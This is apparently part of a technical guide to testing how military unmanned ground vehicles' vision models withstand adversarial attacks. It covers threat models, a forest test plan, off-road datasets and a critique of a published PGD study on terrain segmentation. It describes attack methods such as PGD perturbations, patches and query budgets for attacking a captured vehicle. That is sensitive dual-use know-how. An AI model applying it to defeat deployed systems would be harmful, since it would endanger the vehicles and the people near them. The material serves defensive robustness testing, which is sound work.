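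Attack success rates mean little without a threat model and cannot be compared across different threat models. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, contrasts a trigger planted in a model during training with a patch that makes a robot worse at its task. The two attacks pose different risks even if their success rates match. Tampering with training data also requires different tests than attacking a finished model.

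### What the attacker can touch

An attacker can change either the recorded image (a digital attack) or the scene in front of the camera (a physical attack). *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a digital attacker has no access to the scene, the image capture or the pre-processing. This would be odd on a vehicle, because anyone who can rewrite the images has probably got into the camera, its cable or the onboard computer, and could perhaps freeze the video instead.

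A physical attacker only has to reach ground that the vehicle will cross, but must choose the pattern before the vehicle arrives. A digital attacker can use a new perturbation for every frame. In its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA expects teams to gain access as well as cause the error, for example by hacking a sensor or placing a patch in the scene.

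A successful digital attack shows that a change within the budget can break the model, but not that anyone could produce that change in front of a camera. A successful attack with a printed patch shows that the patch works at the distances and in the light of the test. Carlini and colleagues think that a model that fails under small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too, but they warn that a model that resists small pixel changes may still fail against a realistic attack, such as a patch.

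### What the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system but may be able to submit images and see the results. A grey-box attacker falls in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the weights. According to *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), research often treats each kind of knowledge as either present or absent. An enemy of a UGV is more likely to have partial knowledge, such as knowing that the detector is a public design retrained on private images.

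Yan and Yin divide black-box attacks by what the attacker can see. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the perturbation on a substitute model and hopes it also works on the target. A score-based attack uses the target's confidence scores, and a decision-based attack uses only its final labels. Score-based and decision-based attacks need many queries. NIST reports that recent methods typically need under 1,000, while six years earlier Carlini and colleagues did not consider 100,000 unusual. At ten frames a second, 1,000 queries would take under two minutes in front of the vehicle's camera and 100,000 would take nearly three hours, and the attacker would have to see the model's output throughout. This is hardly possible with a passing vehicle but easy with a captured one on a bench.

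A successful black-box attack is stronger evidence of danger than a successful white-box attack because it requires less knowledge. A successful grey-box attack supports a claim only about attackers with at least the same knowledge. When attacks fail, the white-box result is more informative. A model that withstands every white-box attack within a given budget also withstands every black-box attack within that budget, since the white-box attacker could have used the same perturbations. But no test tries every attack, so failed white-box attacks are evidence of resistance, not proof.

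### Worst-case weakness and the chance of an attack

NIST says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test models against worst-case adversaries. A white-box digital test searches for the most harmful change within the allowed limit, so it estimates how badly the model could fail. It doesn't measure how often attackers will try, gain access or succeed in the field.

Suppose a white-box attack makes a vehicle fail on 90 per cent of the trips on which it is carried out. If an enemy attempts the attack on 10 per cent of trips and gains access in 5 per cent of attempts, it causes a failure on 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.9, or about 0.5 per cent, of trips. If the attempt and access rates are both 50 per cent, the figure is about 22 per cent. The test result is 90 per cent in both cases, so the attempt and access rates have to come from intelligence about the enemy and security checks on the vehicle.

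Real attackers may also use cruder methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages, which had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made by simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring instead of optimisation. The sample excluded attacks that had fooled the detector with high confidence, so the study may have missed the more sophisticated ones. Still, a UGV test that includes PGD should probably also include simple physical cover, such as a tarpaulin and cut branches.

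### Why a failed black-box attack does not show safety

A transfer attack can fail because the substitute model was too different from the target. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed altered stop signs from earlier studies and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4. One sign, built to fool the detector Faster R-CNN, had a success rate of only 5.2 per cent overall, with about 47 per cent at 40 to 45 metres and zero at closer range. Wang and colleagues suspected that their copy of Faster R-CNN differed from the one the sign's designers had attacked. A tester with only this result might have called the detector safe, even though a sign built for this copy might have fooled it.

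Results also vary between finished products. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that published attacks worked 100 per cent of the time against certain functions of some commercial systems but did much worse overall. An attack's failure against one product is therefore weak evidence about how it would perform against another.

The number of runs also limits the conclusion. If an attack fails in all 30 independent runs, its true success rate could still be almost 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This upper bound applies only to the attack the tester used, not to a better one.

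### From a model's error to the vehicle's failure

An attacker's goal determines which error to measure. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, sort detector attacks by outcome, including missed objects, invented objects, wrong labels, shifted bounding boxes and slower processing. A UGV can also misread terrain or misjudge depth. The measures below are suggestions that testers can adapt.

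| Error | Vehicle function | Possible consequence | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object vanishes | Obstacle avoidance, target search | Vehicle hits a log or passes a target | Share of approaches with no detection before the stopping distance |
| Object is invented | Route planning | Vehicle stops or takes a detour | False detections per kilometre, time spent stopped |
| Object is mislabelled | Choice of speed and clearance | Vehicle passes a person as closely as it would a bush | Rate of confusion between classes that need different behaviour |
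| Object is misplaced | Tracking, steering | Vehicle clips the object | Error in the position of the object's nearest edge, in metres |
| Terrain is misread | Cost map | Vehicle enters a ditch or refuses passable grass | IoU for each class, share of routes completed |
| Depth is wrong | Speed control, obstacle avoidance | Vehicle brakes too late or too early | Distance error in metres at each range |
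| Processing slows | The whole driving cycle | Vehicle acts on old images | Longest delay from image to command |

Navigation methods can make opposite terrain errors in the same scene. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) describes a trial, with no attack, in which one method treated a log as passable while another treated the surrounding grass and bush as impassable and found no route. A single accuracy figure could make these errors look alike, so a tester should also record what the vehicle did.

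Slower processing is easy to overlook because every box and label may still be correct. Winter and colleagues describe an attack that adds boxes for nonexistent objects, which overloads the step where a detector removes duplicate boxes. At 25 miles per hour, a vehicle delayed by an extra 0.3 seconds travels more than three metres further before it reacts.

Some road-driving studies already define failure by the vehicle's behaviour. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested attacks intended to stop or steer a simulated car and scored them by measures such as route completion and lane infractions. *AD²* (2026) counts a run as failed if, for example, the car strays more than 30 metres from its route or remains blocked for more than 180 seconds. A UGV on a narrow forest track would need a much tighter limit than 30 metres.

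### A test plan for a forest supply vehicle

Suppose an army wants a UGV to carry supplies along forest tracks at 4 metres per second, and the test is whether it stops for a fallen log or steers around it. The vehicle travels 2 metres during a half-second delay and another 4 while braking at 2 metres per second squared. With a 2-metre margin, a failure occurs if the software has not commanded a stop or a turn around the log by the time the vehicle is 8 metres away.

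The attacker has captured one vehicle, copied its model and arranged for a tampered camera on another. The attacker wants to wreck that second vehicle on a log without alerting an operator watching the video, so the changes must be small. The L-infinity limit is 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, applied to the camera image before any resizing. The attack is PGD with 100 steps and ten random starts for each frame.

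The tester records 150 approaches, each to a different log, at a steady 4 metres per second until the log is 8 metres away. The driving software then processes each recording three times:

1. Unattacked, to count the failures that happen anyway.
2. With random noise that moves every value up or down by 4, to count the failures that any change of this size would cause.
3. With the PGD perturbation.

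Recordings are good enough to test for this failure event. If the software gives the right command early, that approach counts as a pass, even though the recorded vehicle kept going.

The vehicle passes if it fails no more than two of the 150 attacked approaches. Two is the largest number of failures that still shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true failure rate under this attack is below 5 per cent. The same limit applies to the unattacked run. Whoever accepts the risk of losing a vehicle should set the 5 per cent figure before seeing any results.

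Suppose the vehicle fails once without an attack, twice with noise and 60 times with PGD. It has clearly not passed. If the approach that failed without an attack is among the 60, the attack success rate is 59/149, or about 40 per cent. If noise alone had caused 50 failures, the main problem would be poor tolerance of noise, and the army would need a different remedy.

The 40 per cent probably overstates what this attacker could do. The tester can spend minutes on each recorded frame, but the tampered camera, running at ten frames a second, would have only a tenth of a second for each. A real attacker might instead prepare one perturbation for all images, which Winter and colleagues describe as generally less effective. If the vehicle had passed, the tester would need to check that the attack was working. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether more attacks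 succeed, and raising the budget until they all do. Even then, a pass would not show that the vehicle can resist a printed sheet beside the track.

### How the choice goes wrong

A test can be much weaker than it looks if the pixel scale isn't specified. Many vision models first rescale each colour value by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation, often about 0.225 for values between 0 and 1. If the tester applies a budget of 8/255 after this step, the image changes by only about 1.8/255, less than a quarter of the stated amount. Making the budget too large by mistake can produce impossible results. Carlini and colleagues point out that an L-infinity budget of 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale can turn any image solid grey, so if a model still beats random guessing at that budget, the attack or the scale is wrong.

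A threat model can also describe an attacker who could not exist or who would have no use for the attack. An attacker who can only place objects beside a track cannot change every pixel by 4. An attacker who controls the camera and doesn't mind an operator noticing has no reason to keep the changes small. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) lists attacks that would not achieve a real attacker's goals among those likely to pose limited risk. Testing against such attackers may still measure the model's weakness, but it is a poor basis for deciding how to protect a convoy.

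A success measure unrelated to the mission may be the most misleading choice. Wang and colleagues fed the detection rates from their altered stop signs into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control. The most effective sign had a 71.2 per cent success rate against the detector YOLOv2, yet the car never ran a stop sign in ten runs at each of three speeds. Four other combinations of sign and detector also caused no violations. They explain that the attacks rarely worked in the range that mattered, so the car was already tracking each sign before it reached its minimum braking distance.

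Their detection rates suggest another reason for the 71.2 per cent. That figure equals YOLOv2's average miss rate over nine distance ranges, including five beyond 20 metres where the detector never found even the unaltered sign. The same average for the unaltered sign is 66.4 per cent, so the attack itself accounts for only about 5 points of its success rate.

The car's perfect record did not show that it was safe, either. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the sign's apparent size, the car's braking and its driving software, the violation rate rose by around 70 per cent. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) uses this result to argue for tests on real vehicle hardware, where each command changes what the camera records next. Simplified driving software can also distort the outcome. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks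 on autonomous vehicles, found that even simple error tolerance can change whether an attack works. The forest test should therefore use the same tracking and planning software as the vehicle, with the same settings.

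## Choosing and building a test dataset

The forest test in the previous section needs recordings of 150 approaches, each to a different log. A tester can make these recordings or look for them in a public dataset that is already labelled. Existing labels could save a lot of time. *Survey on Datasets for Perception in Unstructured Outdoor Environments* (Mortimer and Maehlisch, 2024) reports that labelling every pixel of one image can take a person more than an hour on average. But researchers made most off-road datasets to train and compare terrain models, and a dataset that works well for that may be a poor choice for testing attacks in clutter.

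### The off-road sets

The table compares six datasets. Its figures come mainly from that survey and from three papers that introduced datasets: *RELLIS-3D Dataset* (Jiang, Osteen and colleagues, 2020), *The GOOSE Dataset for Perception in Unstructured Environments* (Mortimer, Hagmanns and colleagues, 2023) and *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (Min, Mei and colleagues, 2025), which describes ORAD-3D. The details of RUGD come from Dataset Ninja, a website that catalogues datasets. A dash marks a detail to confirm with the publisher.

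| Set | Labelled images | Sensors | Classes | Terrain | Weather and light | Licence | Official split (training / validation / test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freiburg Forest (DeepScene) | 366 | Colour, near-infrared and stereo cameras | 6 or 7 | Forest | – | Non-commercial use only | Training and test lists |
| Yamaha-CMU (YCOR) | 1,076 | Colour camera, lidar | 8 | Four locations | Several seasons, varied light | – | – |
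| RUGD | 7,546 | Colour camera | 24 | Creek, park, trail, village | Harsh shadows, changing light | – | Whole videos, about 64 / 10 / 26% |
| RELLIS-3D | 6,235 | Colour and stereo cameras, lidar | 20 | Three trails at one site | Fairly constant light | See project page | 3,302 / 983 / 1,672 |
| GOOSE | 10,000 | Colour, near-infrared and thermal cameras, lidar, radar | 64 | Mostly off-road, some urban | All seasons, varied weather | CC BY-SA 4.0 | 7,830 / 960 / 1,210, test labels not public |
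| ORAD-3D | 57,808 | Cameras, lidar | Drivable area and hazards | Ten types, from forest to mud | Sun, rain, fog, snow, day and night | – | 39,927 / 5,717 / 12,164 |

For a test that needs many different places, GOOSE probably offers more variety than ORAD-3D, although ORAD-3D has almost six times as many images. ORAD-3D's frames come from 145 sequences of about 100 metres each, an average of one frame every 25 centimetres. GOOSE has one labelled moment for every 5 to 10 seconds of driving, spread over 234 sequences.

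A tester should also prefer a dataset recorded from about the height of the vehicle under test, because grass that fills a low camera's view may hide nothing from a higher one. RUGD's camera was less than 25 centimetres above the ground on a small robot, while GOOSE's was 1.57 metres up, behind the windscreen of a modified Volkswagen. Among newer work, *Excavating in the Wild* (2024) extends GOOSE to other platforms, and *GO* (Jiang, Viswanath and colleagues, 2025) provides labelled data from a ground robot with six types of sensor.

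Datasets that anyone can download may still restrict how testers use them. The University of Freiburg allows only non-commercial use of its set, which could exclude a company testing a product. The terms for RELLIS-3D are on the Texas A&M University project page. The Academic Torrents listing for *The GOOSE Dataset for Perception in Unstructured Environments* gives a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use but requires anyone who publishes an adapted version, such as a set of images altered for an attack, to use the same licence. Academic Torrents is not the dataset's official site, so a tester should confirm the terms on the official one.

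GOOSE's test labels are hidden, which protects the benchmark but makes attacks harder to run. PGD normally uses the correct labels to compute the loss. A tester could use the model's output on the clean images instead, but would still have no labels for scoring the result. The 960 validation images are the practical alternative if the developers did not use them to tune the model. In *Technical Report for ICRA 2025 GOOSE 2D Semantic Segmentation Challenge*, Kim, Lee and An (2025) compared training methods on validation images from GOOSE and its extension. Their model reached an mIoU of 88.8 per cent on those images and 84.5 per cent on the hidden test set. The test images may be harder, but some of the gap could come from choosing the method that did best on the validation images.

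Copies of a dataset can also differ. The RELLIS-3D and GOOSE papers give RUGD's size as 7,546 labelled images, while Dataset Ninja gives 7,453 in its description and counts 7,436 in its own copy. A test report should therefore list the files used.

### Noisy labels and merged classes

A segmentation score measures how closely a model's output matches labels that people drew, and off-road labels contain many errors. Choi and An (2025), in *Terrain-Enhanced Resolution-aware Refinement Attention for Off-Road Segmentation*, describe thick, inconsistent boundaries and labels that drift within a sequence. They regard these problems as unavoidable in off-road scenes, not as faults particular to RUGD or RELLIS-3D. In one of their RUGD examples, the labels do not line up with the scene, and an earlier model reproduces the mistakes.

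Label noise can make an attack look weaker than it is. Suppose a model separates only grass from bush, and a share q of the labels is wrong, independently of the model's errors. A pixel counts as correct if the model and the label are both right or both wrong. If the model's true accuracy is a, its measured accuracy is

a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q

If 10 per cent of the labels in cluttered scenes are wrong in a two-class task, a true accuracy of 90 per cent measures as 82 per cent, while a true accuracy of 50 per cent still measures as 50. An attack that lowers true accuracy by 40 points therefore appears to lower it by 32. In general, the measured drop is the true drop multiplied by 1 − 2q, where q is the fraction of wrong labels. If only 2 per cent of labels are wrong on open ground, the same attack appears to lower accuracy by 38 points there. A tester could wrongly conclude that clutter protects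 the model, when the difference comes from the higher rate of label errors in cluttered scenes.

The tester can estimate the noise by having two people independently label a sample of images from each clutter group. The tester can also report scores with and without a narrow band of pixels along every boundary. Counting the pixels whose predicted class changes under attack requires no labels, but the count includes wrong answers that became right, so it cannot replace an accuracy score. Jiang and colleagues had a single annotator label each run of RELLIS-3D frames. This makes the labels within a run more consistent, but one person's habits can then affect a whole clutter group.

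Merging classes also hides errors, as with gravel and grass in Choi and An's six groups. Another of their RUGD groups contains trees, poles and logs. In Dataset Ninja's copy, trees appear in 7,408 images and cover 39 per cent of each on average, while logs appear in 2,546 and cover 1.8 per cent. In total, logs therefore cover less than 2 per cent as much area as trees. If a model segmented this group perfectly, an attack that made it label every log as a tree would not change the group's IoU, and one that made it label every log as ground would lower the IoU by less than two points.

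A tester should keep the original classes or merge only those that require the same behaviour from the vehicle. CaT, another dataset in Mortimer and Maehlisch's survey, follows this principle by labelling ground according to whether a saloon car, a pickup or an off-road vehicle can cross it.

### Neighbouring frames and familiar sites

Most of RUGD's videos run at about 15 frames a second, with a label on every fifth frame. The robot's top speed was 1 metre per second, so successive labelled images are at most about 33 centimetres apart. A random split would give almost every test image a near-copy in the training set. RUGD's official split avoids this by keeping each video within a single set. It also reserves two difficult videos for testing: the only one with much rock bed, and one with so much jitter that many frames are blurred.

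Putting different videos in the training and test sets is not enough if several show the same place. All five RELLIS-3D sequences come from one research site, and three follow the same trail on different days or in different directions. Jiang and colleagues deliberately included some test scenes that resemble the training scenes and some that do not. A high score on this test set is therefore weak evidence that a model will work well in a forest absent from its training data.

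*OT-Drive* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how unfamiliar conditions, without an attack, affect models. It sorted test scenes by whether the same combination of weather, time of day and road type occurred in training. On ORFD, an older off-road set, OFF-Net's mIoU was 92.3 per cent in familiar conditions and 68.4 per cent in unfamiliar ones, while ROD, a camera-only model, lost 5 points. On ORAD-3D, however, OFF-Net lost 2.5 points and ROD lost 8. The unfamiliar part of ORFD has about 700 frames but only two scenes, and the unfamiliar part of ORAD-3D has four scenes. With so few scenes, a single unusual one could decide which model looks better.

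It is not always clear which split a published result is based on. Choi and An's 2025 paper describes training on four RELLIS-3D sequences and testing on the fifth, while their 2026 paper describes the standard split. Yet both papers give identical RELLIS-3D scores for 14 other models, so a reader cannot tell which split produced those scores.

A supplier may have trained its model on the same public images that the tester plans to use. The tester should ask for a list of the training data and, for the final test, record new images at a site the developers have never used.

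### Attacks and attack software

According to their published descriptions, none of the six sets includes attacked images, so the tester has to create the attacks. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a DARPA programme, produced several resources that can help. APRICOT (Adversarial Patches Rearranged In COnText) is a dataset for repeatable research on physical patches. It concerns object detectors, so it cannot be used to test terrain labels.

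The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is software for evaluating and defending models, and Armory is a testbed for running repeatable, large-scale evaluations of defences. Google Research has a collection of "test dummies", each built around a common idea for a defence, which testers can practise breaking before they judge a real defence.

It is unclear whether anyone still maintains these resources. DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, lists them as available but gives no release dates or maintenance status. Its list is almost word for word the same as the one in DOT&E's *GARD* (2022), a notice from the Pentagon's operational test office, so the list may be several years out of date. Before relying on the software, a tester should check the date of the latest release, install it alongside the vehicle's own software and reproduce a known result. The linear scorer with 10,000 inputs is convenient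 for this because a budget of 0.01 per input should shift its score by exactly 1.0. A different shift would suggest a mistake in the attack or the pixel scale.

*Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation of Autonomous Systems in Unstructured Off-Road Environments* (2025), a conference paper from Beihang University, presents a robustness benchmark with complex background distractions and real-world obstacles. Its dataset is much closer to what a UGV tester needs. However, the university's record of the paper has no download link, and the abstract includes no promise of a release, so there is no sign that the data are public. The paper's attacks are covered in "Testing terrain segmentation with digital attacks".

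### Building a clutter-graded set

To compare levels of clutter, a tester has to measure it repeatably. The suggested method measures clutter in a window around each target, three times the target's width and height, excluding the target's own pixels.

| Measure | How to compute it | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Edge density | Share of window pixels that an edge detector marks as edges | Use the same image size and detector settings throughout |
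| Vegetation cover | Share of window pixels that people labelled as grass, bush or tree | Do not use labels from the model under test |
| Object count | Number of other separate objects in the window | Set a minimum size |
| Target size | Number of visible target pixels | Record separately how much of the target is hidden |
| Target-background contrast | Difference in mean brightness between target and window, divided by the window's standard deviation | Check colour as well |

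The contrast measure accounts for background texture. A log 20 grey levels darker than smooth soil with a standard deviation of 8 has a contrast of 2.5, but the same difference among sunlit leaves with a standard deviation of 25 gives a contrast of 0.8.

The tester can then build the set as follows:

1. Record each target in its own sequence, at several sites and with the same range of distances.
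2. Compute the five measures from a clean image at one fixed distance. Grass that hides a log at 40 metres may not hide it at 10.
3. Rank the targets by edge density, vegetation cover, object count and lack of contrast, then average the four ranks. The lowest third forms the low-clutter group and the highest third the high-clutter group.
4. Match the two groups on target size, for example by pairing each target with one of similar size from the other group.
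5. Save the group lists before running any attack. Otherwise, it is tempting to move the dividing line until the expected difference appears.
6. Keep all frames of a sequence together. If some images serve to develop the attack, use different sites for the final test.
7. Run the model on every image clean, with random noise and with the attack, and store the three results together.

An average rank is useful for forming groups, but it can hide the cause of a difference between them. Dense leaves and a row of similar-looking logs could have the same rank but affect an attack differently. The tester should keep the separate measures and check afterwards whether one of them explains the result.

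The last step runs the clean and attacked tests on the same logs, so the results differ only because of the attack. Pasting the same object onto many backgrounds, as in *ContextShift*, would give even closer control over size, but the pasting could introduce errors. "Testing object detectors in images and simulation" covers simulated scenes, which offer similar control.

### How many objects the test needs

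Suppose the tester expects an attack success rate of 30 per cent in low clutter and 40 per cent in high clutter. The test should have 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference if it is real. At 5 per cent significance, it should also have only a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of independent objects needed in each group is approximately

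n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to 5 per cent significance and 0.84 to 80 per cent power. With p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.4, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 = 353

or about 350 objects in each group. Smaller differences require far more. Telling 30 per cent from 35 per cent takes about 1,370 objects per group.

Targets that the detector misses without the attack do not count, so the tester has to record more than 350. If the detector finds 90 per cent of clean targets in low clutter and 60 per cent in high clutter, the test needs about 390 targets in low clutter and 585 in high clutter. Labelling every pixel of one image per target, at an hour per image, would take 975 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Labelling only the target and the window around it would take much less time.

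Recording 350 frames of one log does not solve the problem. The frames share the same bark, background and light, so if the attack works in one frame, it will probably work in the next. Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the frames are independent and 1 if they always have the same outcome. The information in m frames is equivalent to that in

m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

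independent frames. With ρ = 0.5, 350 frames are worth about two independent ones. Even with ρ = 0.1, they are worth fewer than ten. More frames cannot raise the number above 1/ρ, and no number of frames of one log can show how much results vary between logs.

Spreading the frames over more logs helps. Ten frames from each of 35 logs, with ρ = 0.5, are worth about 64 independent cases. The simplest approach is to count one result per log, such as whether the software commanded a stop in time. Logs from the same site can still resemble one another, so 353 is a minimum. RELLIS-3D's 6,235 images come from only about 25 minutes of driving, so it is unlikely to contain enough independent obstacles for this comparison.

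### When distance looks like clutter

A high-clutter group often contains more distant targets, because people tend to photograph a clear target from close by and an obscured one from wherever they can see it. Suppose an attack succeeds against 20 per cent of nearby targets and 50 per cent of distant ones, regardless of clutter. The low-clutter group has 80 nearby and 20 distant targets, while the high-clutter group has 20 nearby and 80 distant. The overall success rates are 26 per cent for the low-clutter group and 44 per cent for the high-clutter group, even though clutter has no effect.

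Comparing only targets at similar distances would remove the difference. The same problem arises if the tester takes open scenes from GOOSE and cluttered ones from RUGD, because the two datasets use different cameras, heights and labelling rules. The open and cluttered scenes should come from the same vehicle and camera.

### When the obstacle is missing

An attack test cannot measure failures on an obstacle that the model misses even without an attack. Two image models that Jiang and colleagues trained on RELLIS-3D had an IoU of zero and 2.9 per cent for logs, although both averaged above 50 per cent over all classes. Sky, grass, trees and bushes make up 94 per cent of the labelled pixels, and Jiang and colleagues think this imbalance is the main reason for the poor results on rare classes.

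If no log pixels are correctly labelled, the attack success rate for logs is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Some evaluation software skips undefined values and averages the remaining classes, so the final figure may look complete even though it excludes the obstacle that matters. A tester should therefore report the number of separate targets and the clean result for each class before giving any attack score.

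None of the 64 classes in the GOOSE dataset is for logs, so a tester would have to find and relabel them. RUGD has a log class, but its 2,546 images with logs show far fewer different logs because successive images are so close together. Either dataset could help the tester check the attack software, but the forest test still needs its own recordings of 150 different logs.

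## Testing terrain segmentation with digital attacks

Testing a terrain model with digital attacks requires no fieldwork, but it does require labelled images, full access to the model and a few hours or days of computing. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) describes an early attack of this kind on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes filmed from a car. The altered images made a network replace the correct labels across whole regions with plausible but wrong ones. On a forest track, the equivalent would be a model labelling a ditch as unbroken grass.

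*Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* points out that digital attacks do not transfer well to the real world, although researchers still use them to evaluate safety-critical systems.

### The order of the runs

The tester should run the model with the vehicle's own resizing and colour scaling, in this order:

1. Run the model on the clean test images and record the IoU for each class. The attacks must use these same images.
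2. Add random noise that moves every pixel value up or down by the full budget. Repeat this with several random draws.
3. Run PGD with L-infinity budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, using 10, 40 and 200 steps for each budget.
4. Repeat the longest runs with attacks designed for segmentation, and with a loss that counts only obstacle pixels.
5. Build perturbations on a different model and apply them to the vehicle's model.
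6. For each image and budget, keep the result of whichever attack did the most damage.

In the third run, the step size times the number of steps should be at least twice the budget, so that a pixel value can cross the whole allowed range. If 200 steps do clearly more damage than 40, even 200 may be too few. At a tenth of a second per step, 200 steps on 300 images take 100 minutes for each budget.

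The obstacle-only loss is there because an attack on the average loss over all pixels gains little by erasing a small log.

The results should list each class's IoU on clean, noisy and attacked images. They should also show which class the lost pixels changed to, because a vehicle may still avoid a log labelled "bush" but drive into one labelled "grass". Choi and An report a separate boundary IoU, computed only in a thin band around the edges between classes. This helps distinguish an attack that shifts the blurred edge of a bush from one that relabels the whole bush.

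### The Kaiserslautern study

The fullest published test of this kind on off-road images appears to be *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks* (Deoli, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), from a robotics laboratory at RPTU Kaiserslautern in Germany. The laboratory uses an off-road truck, a Unimog U5023, and has worked on adjusting the truck's traction to the terrain labels. Deoli and colleagues merged the Freiburg Forest and Yamaha-CMU datasets into 1,442 images, using 794 for training, 360 for validation and 288 for testing.

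*Evaluation of Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks* (Deoli, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a short conference version, lists the ten classes. Four describe plants: trees, grass the vehicle can cross, vegetation it cannot cross, and vegetation in general. The other six are smooth trails, rough trails, puddles, obstacles, sky and background. Some of the plant classes seem to overlap. For example, a bush could be "vegetation" or "non-traversable vegetation".

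The study compared two segmentation networks, U-Net and LinkNet, which the team chose because they work with few training images. According to the project's code page, *adversarial attacks on segmentation*, ordinary training started from weights pretrained on KITTI's road scenes. After 100 passes through the training images, both networks had an IoU of 0.69 on the clean validation images.

The team then attacked both networks on the test images using PGD, once with an L2 limit and once with an L-infinity limit. They also trained new copies of each network on attacked images and tested those the same way.

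| Training | Network | IoU, L2 attack | IoU, L-infinity attack | Loss, L2 attack | Loss, L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | U-Net | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 9.73 |
| Ordinary | LinkNet | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 5.98 |
| On L2 attacks | U-Net | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 6.71 |
| On L2 attacks | LinkNet | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 5.18 |
| On L-infinity attacks | U-Net | 0.52 | 0.56 | 1.27 | 1.35 |
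| On L-infinity attacks | LinkNet | 0.55 | 0.58 | 1.28 | 1.31 |

At face value, the L-infinity attack lowered the ordinary U-Net's score by 30 points and the ordinary LinkNet's by only 11. This is good evidence that PGD can damage off-road segmentation, but the size of the damage and which network is more vulnerable are much less certain.

### Problems with the attacked scores

The 30-point drop is the difference between a clean score on the validation set and an attacked score on the test set. Deoli and colleagues give no clean test score. The test images may well be easier, since the U-Net trained on L2 attacks scored 0.71 on them while under attack, which is higher than the ordinary U-Net's score on clean validation images. If the ordinary U-Net's clean test score was 0.75, the L-infinity attack lowered its score by 36 points.

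The strength of the attacks is also unclear. The study lists a budget of 10 and a step size of 0.1 for adversarial training but gives no pixel scale, and it doesn't state the number of steps for the test attacks. On a 0 to 255 scale, an L-infinity budget of 10 is slightly above the common choice of 8. A pixel value would need 100 steps to reach that limit, and 20 steps could move it by only 2 levels. On a 0 to 1 scale, the same budget sets no limit, and 10 steps could turn a black pixel white.

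The study's only hint about the scale is that a later part keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. If the test attacks used the same range, an L-infinity budget of 10 could have let them turn every image solid grey. LinkNet's score of 0.58 would then mean that the attack had barely searched the changes it was allowed to make.

The L2 budget is just as uncertain. An L2 change of 10, spread evenly over a 640 by 480 colour image, moves each value by about 2.7 levels if the scale is 0 to 1, but by only about 0.01 levels if it is 0 to 255. The L2 and L-infinity results may therefore differ mostly because the changes differ in size.

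An L-infinity limit of 10 allows every change that an L2 limit of 10 allows, because no single value can change by more than the L2 size of the whole perturbation. A thorough L-infinity attack should therefore do at least as much damage as an L2 attack with the same limit. The loss values match this expectation in all six rows of the table, but the IoU values contradict it in three.

This may be partly because PGD raises the loss, which can increase without any label changing. The loss for one pixel is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. Lowering p from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the loss from 4.6 to 9.2, but the pixel was already misclassified.

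This could explain the two L-infinity-trained networks, where the IoU is 3 or 4 points out of order. It is less convincing for the LinkNet trained on L2 attacks, which has an IoU of 0.70 with a loss of 5.18 under one attack and 0.61 with a loss of 0.41 under the other. Swapping those two IoU values would bring them within a point of U-Net's 0.71 and 0.60. A swap in the published table seems the simplest explanation, though nothing in the study confirms it.

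The study reports a single IoU across all ten classes, so a reader can't tell whether the attacks made the model miss obstacles or mainly made it confuse smooth trail with rough trail.

### Training on attacked and "robustified" images

Training on L2 attacks raised U-Net's IoU by 23 points under the L2 attack and 21 points under the L-infinity attack, but the predicted masks still separated surface types poorly. Training on L-infinity attacks gave smaller gains of 4 and 17 points, respectively.

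Compared with ordinary training, L-infinity adversarial training left LinkNet's IoU at 0.58 under the L-infinity attack and lowered it from 0.60 to 0.55 under the L2 attack. LinkNet's loss under the L2 attack rose from 0.76 to 1.28 in Deoli and colleagues' table, although they write that its loss decreased under both attacks. They conclude that training on a broad family of attacks protects against narrower ones. The study doesn't report clean test scores for the adversarially trained networks, so the training's effect on performance with ordinary images is unknown.

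The team then tried to remove fragile features from the images themselves, following a method from "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features". They removed the output layer from an adversarially trained network so that it turned each image into a list of feature values. For each training image, they took a different, randomly chosen image and altered it over 100 rounds until its feature values came close to the training image's. They then gave the altered image the training image's labels. If the network relies only on robust features, the altered image should contain only those features.

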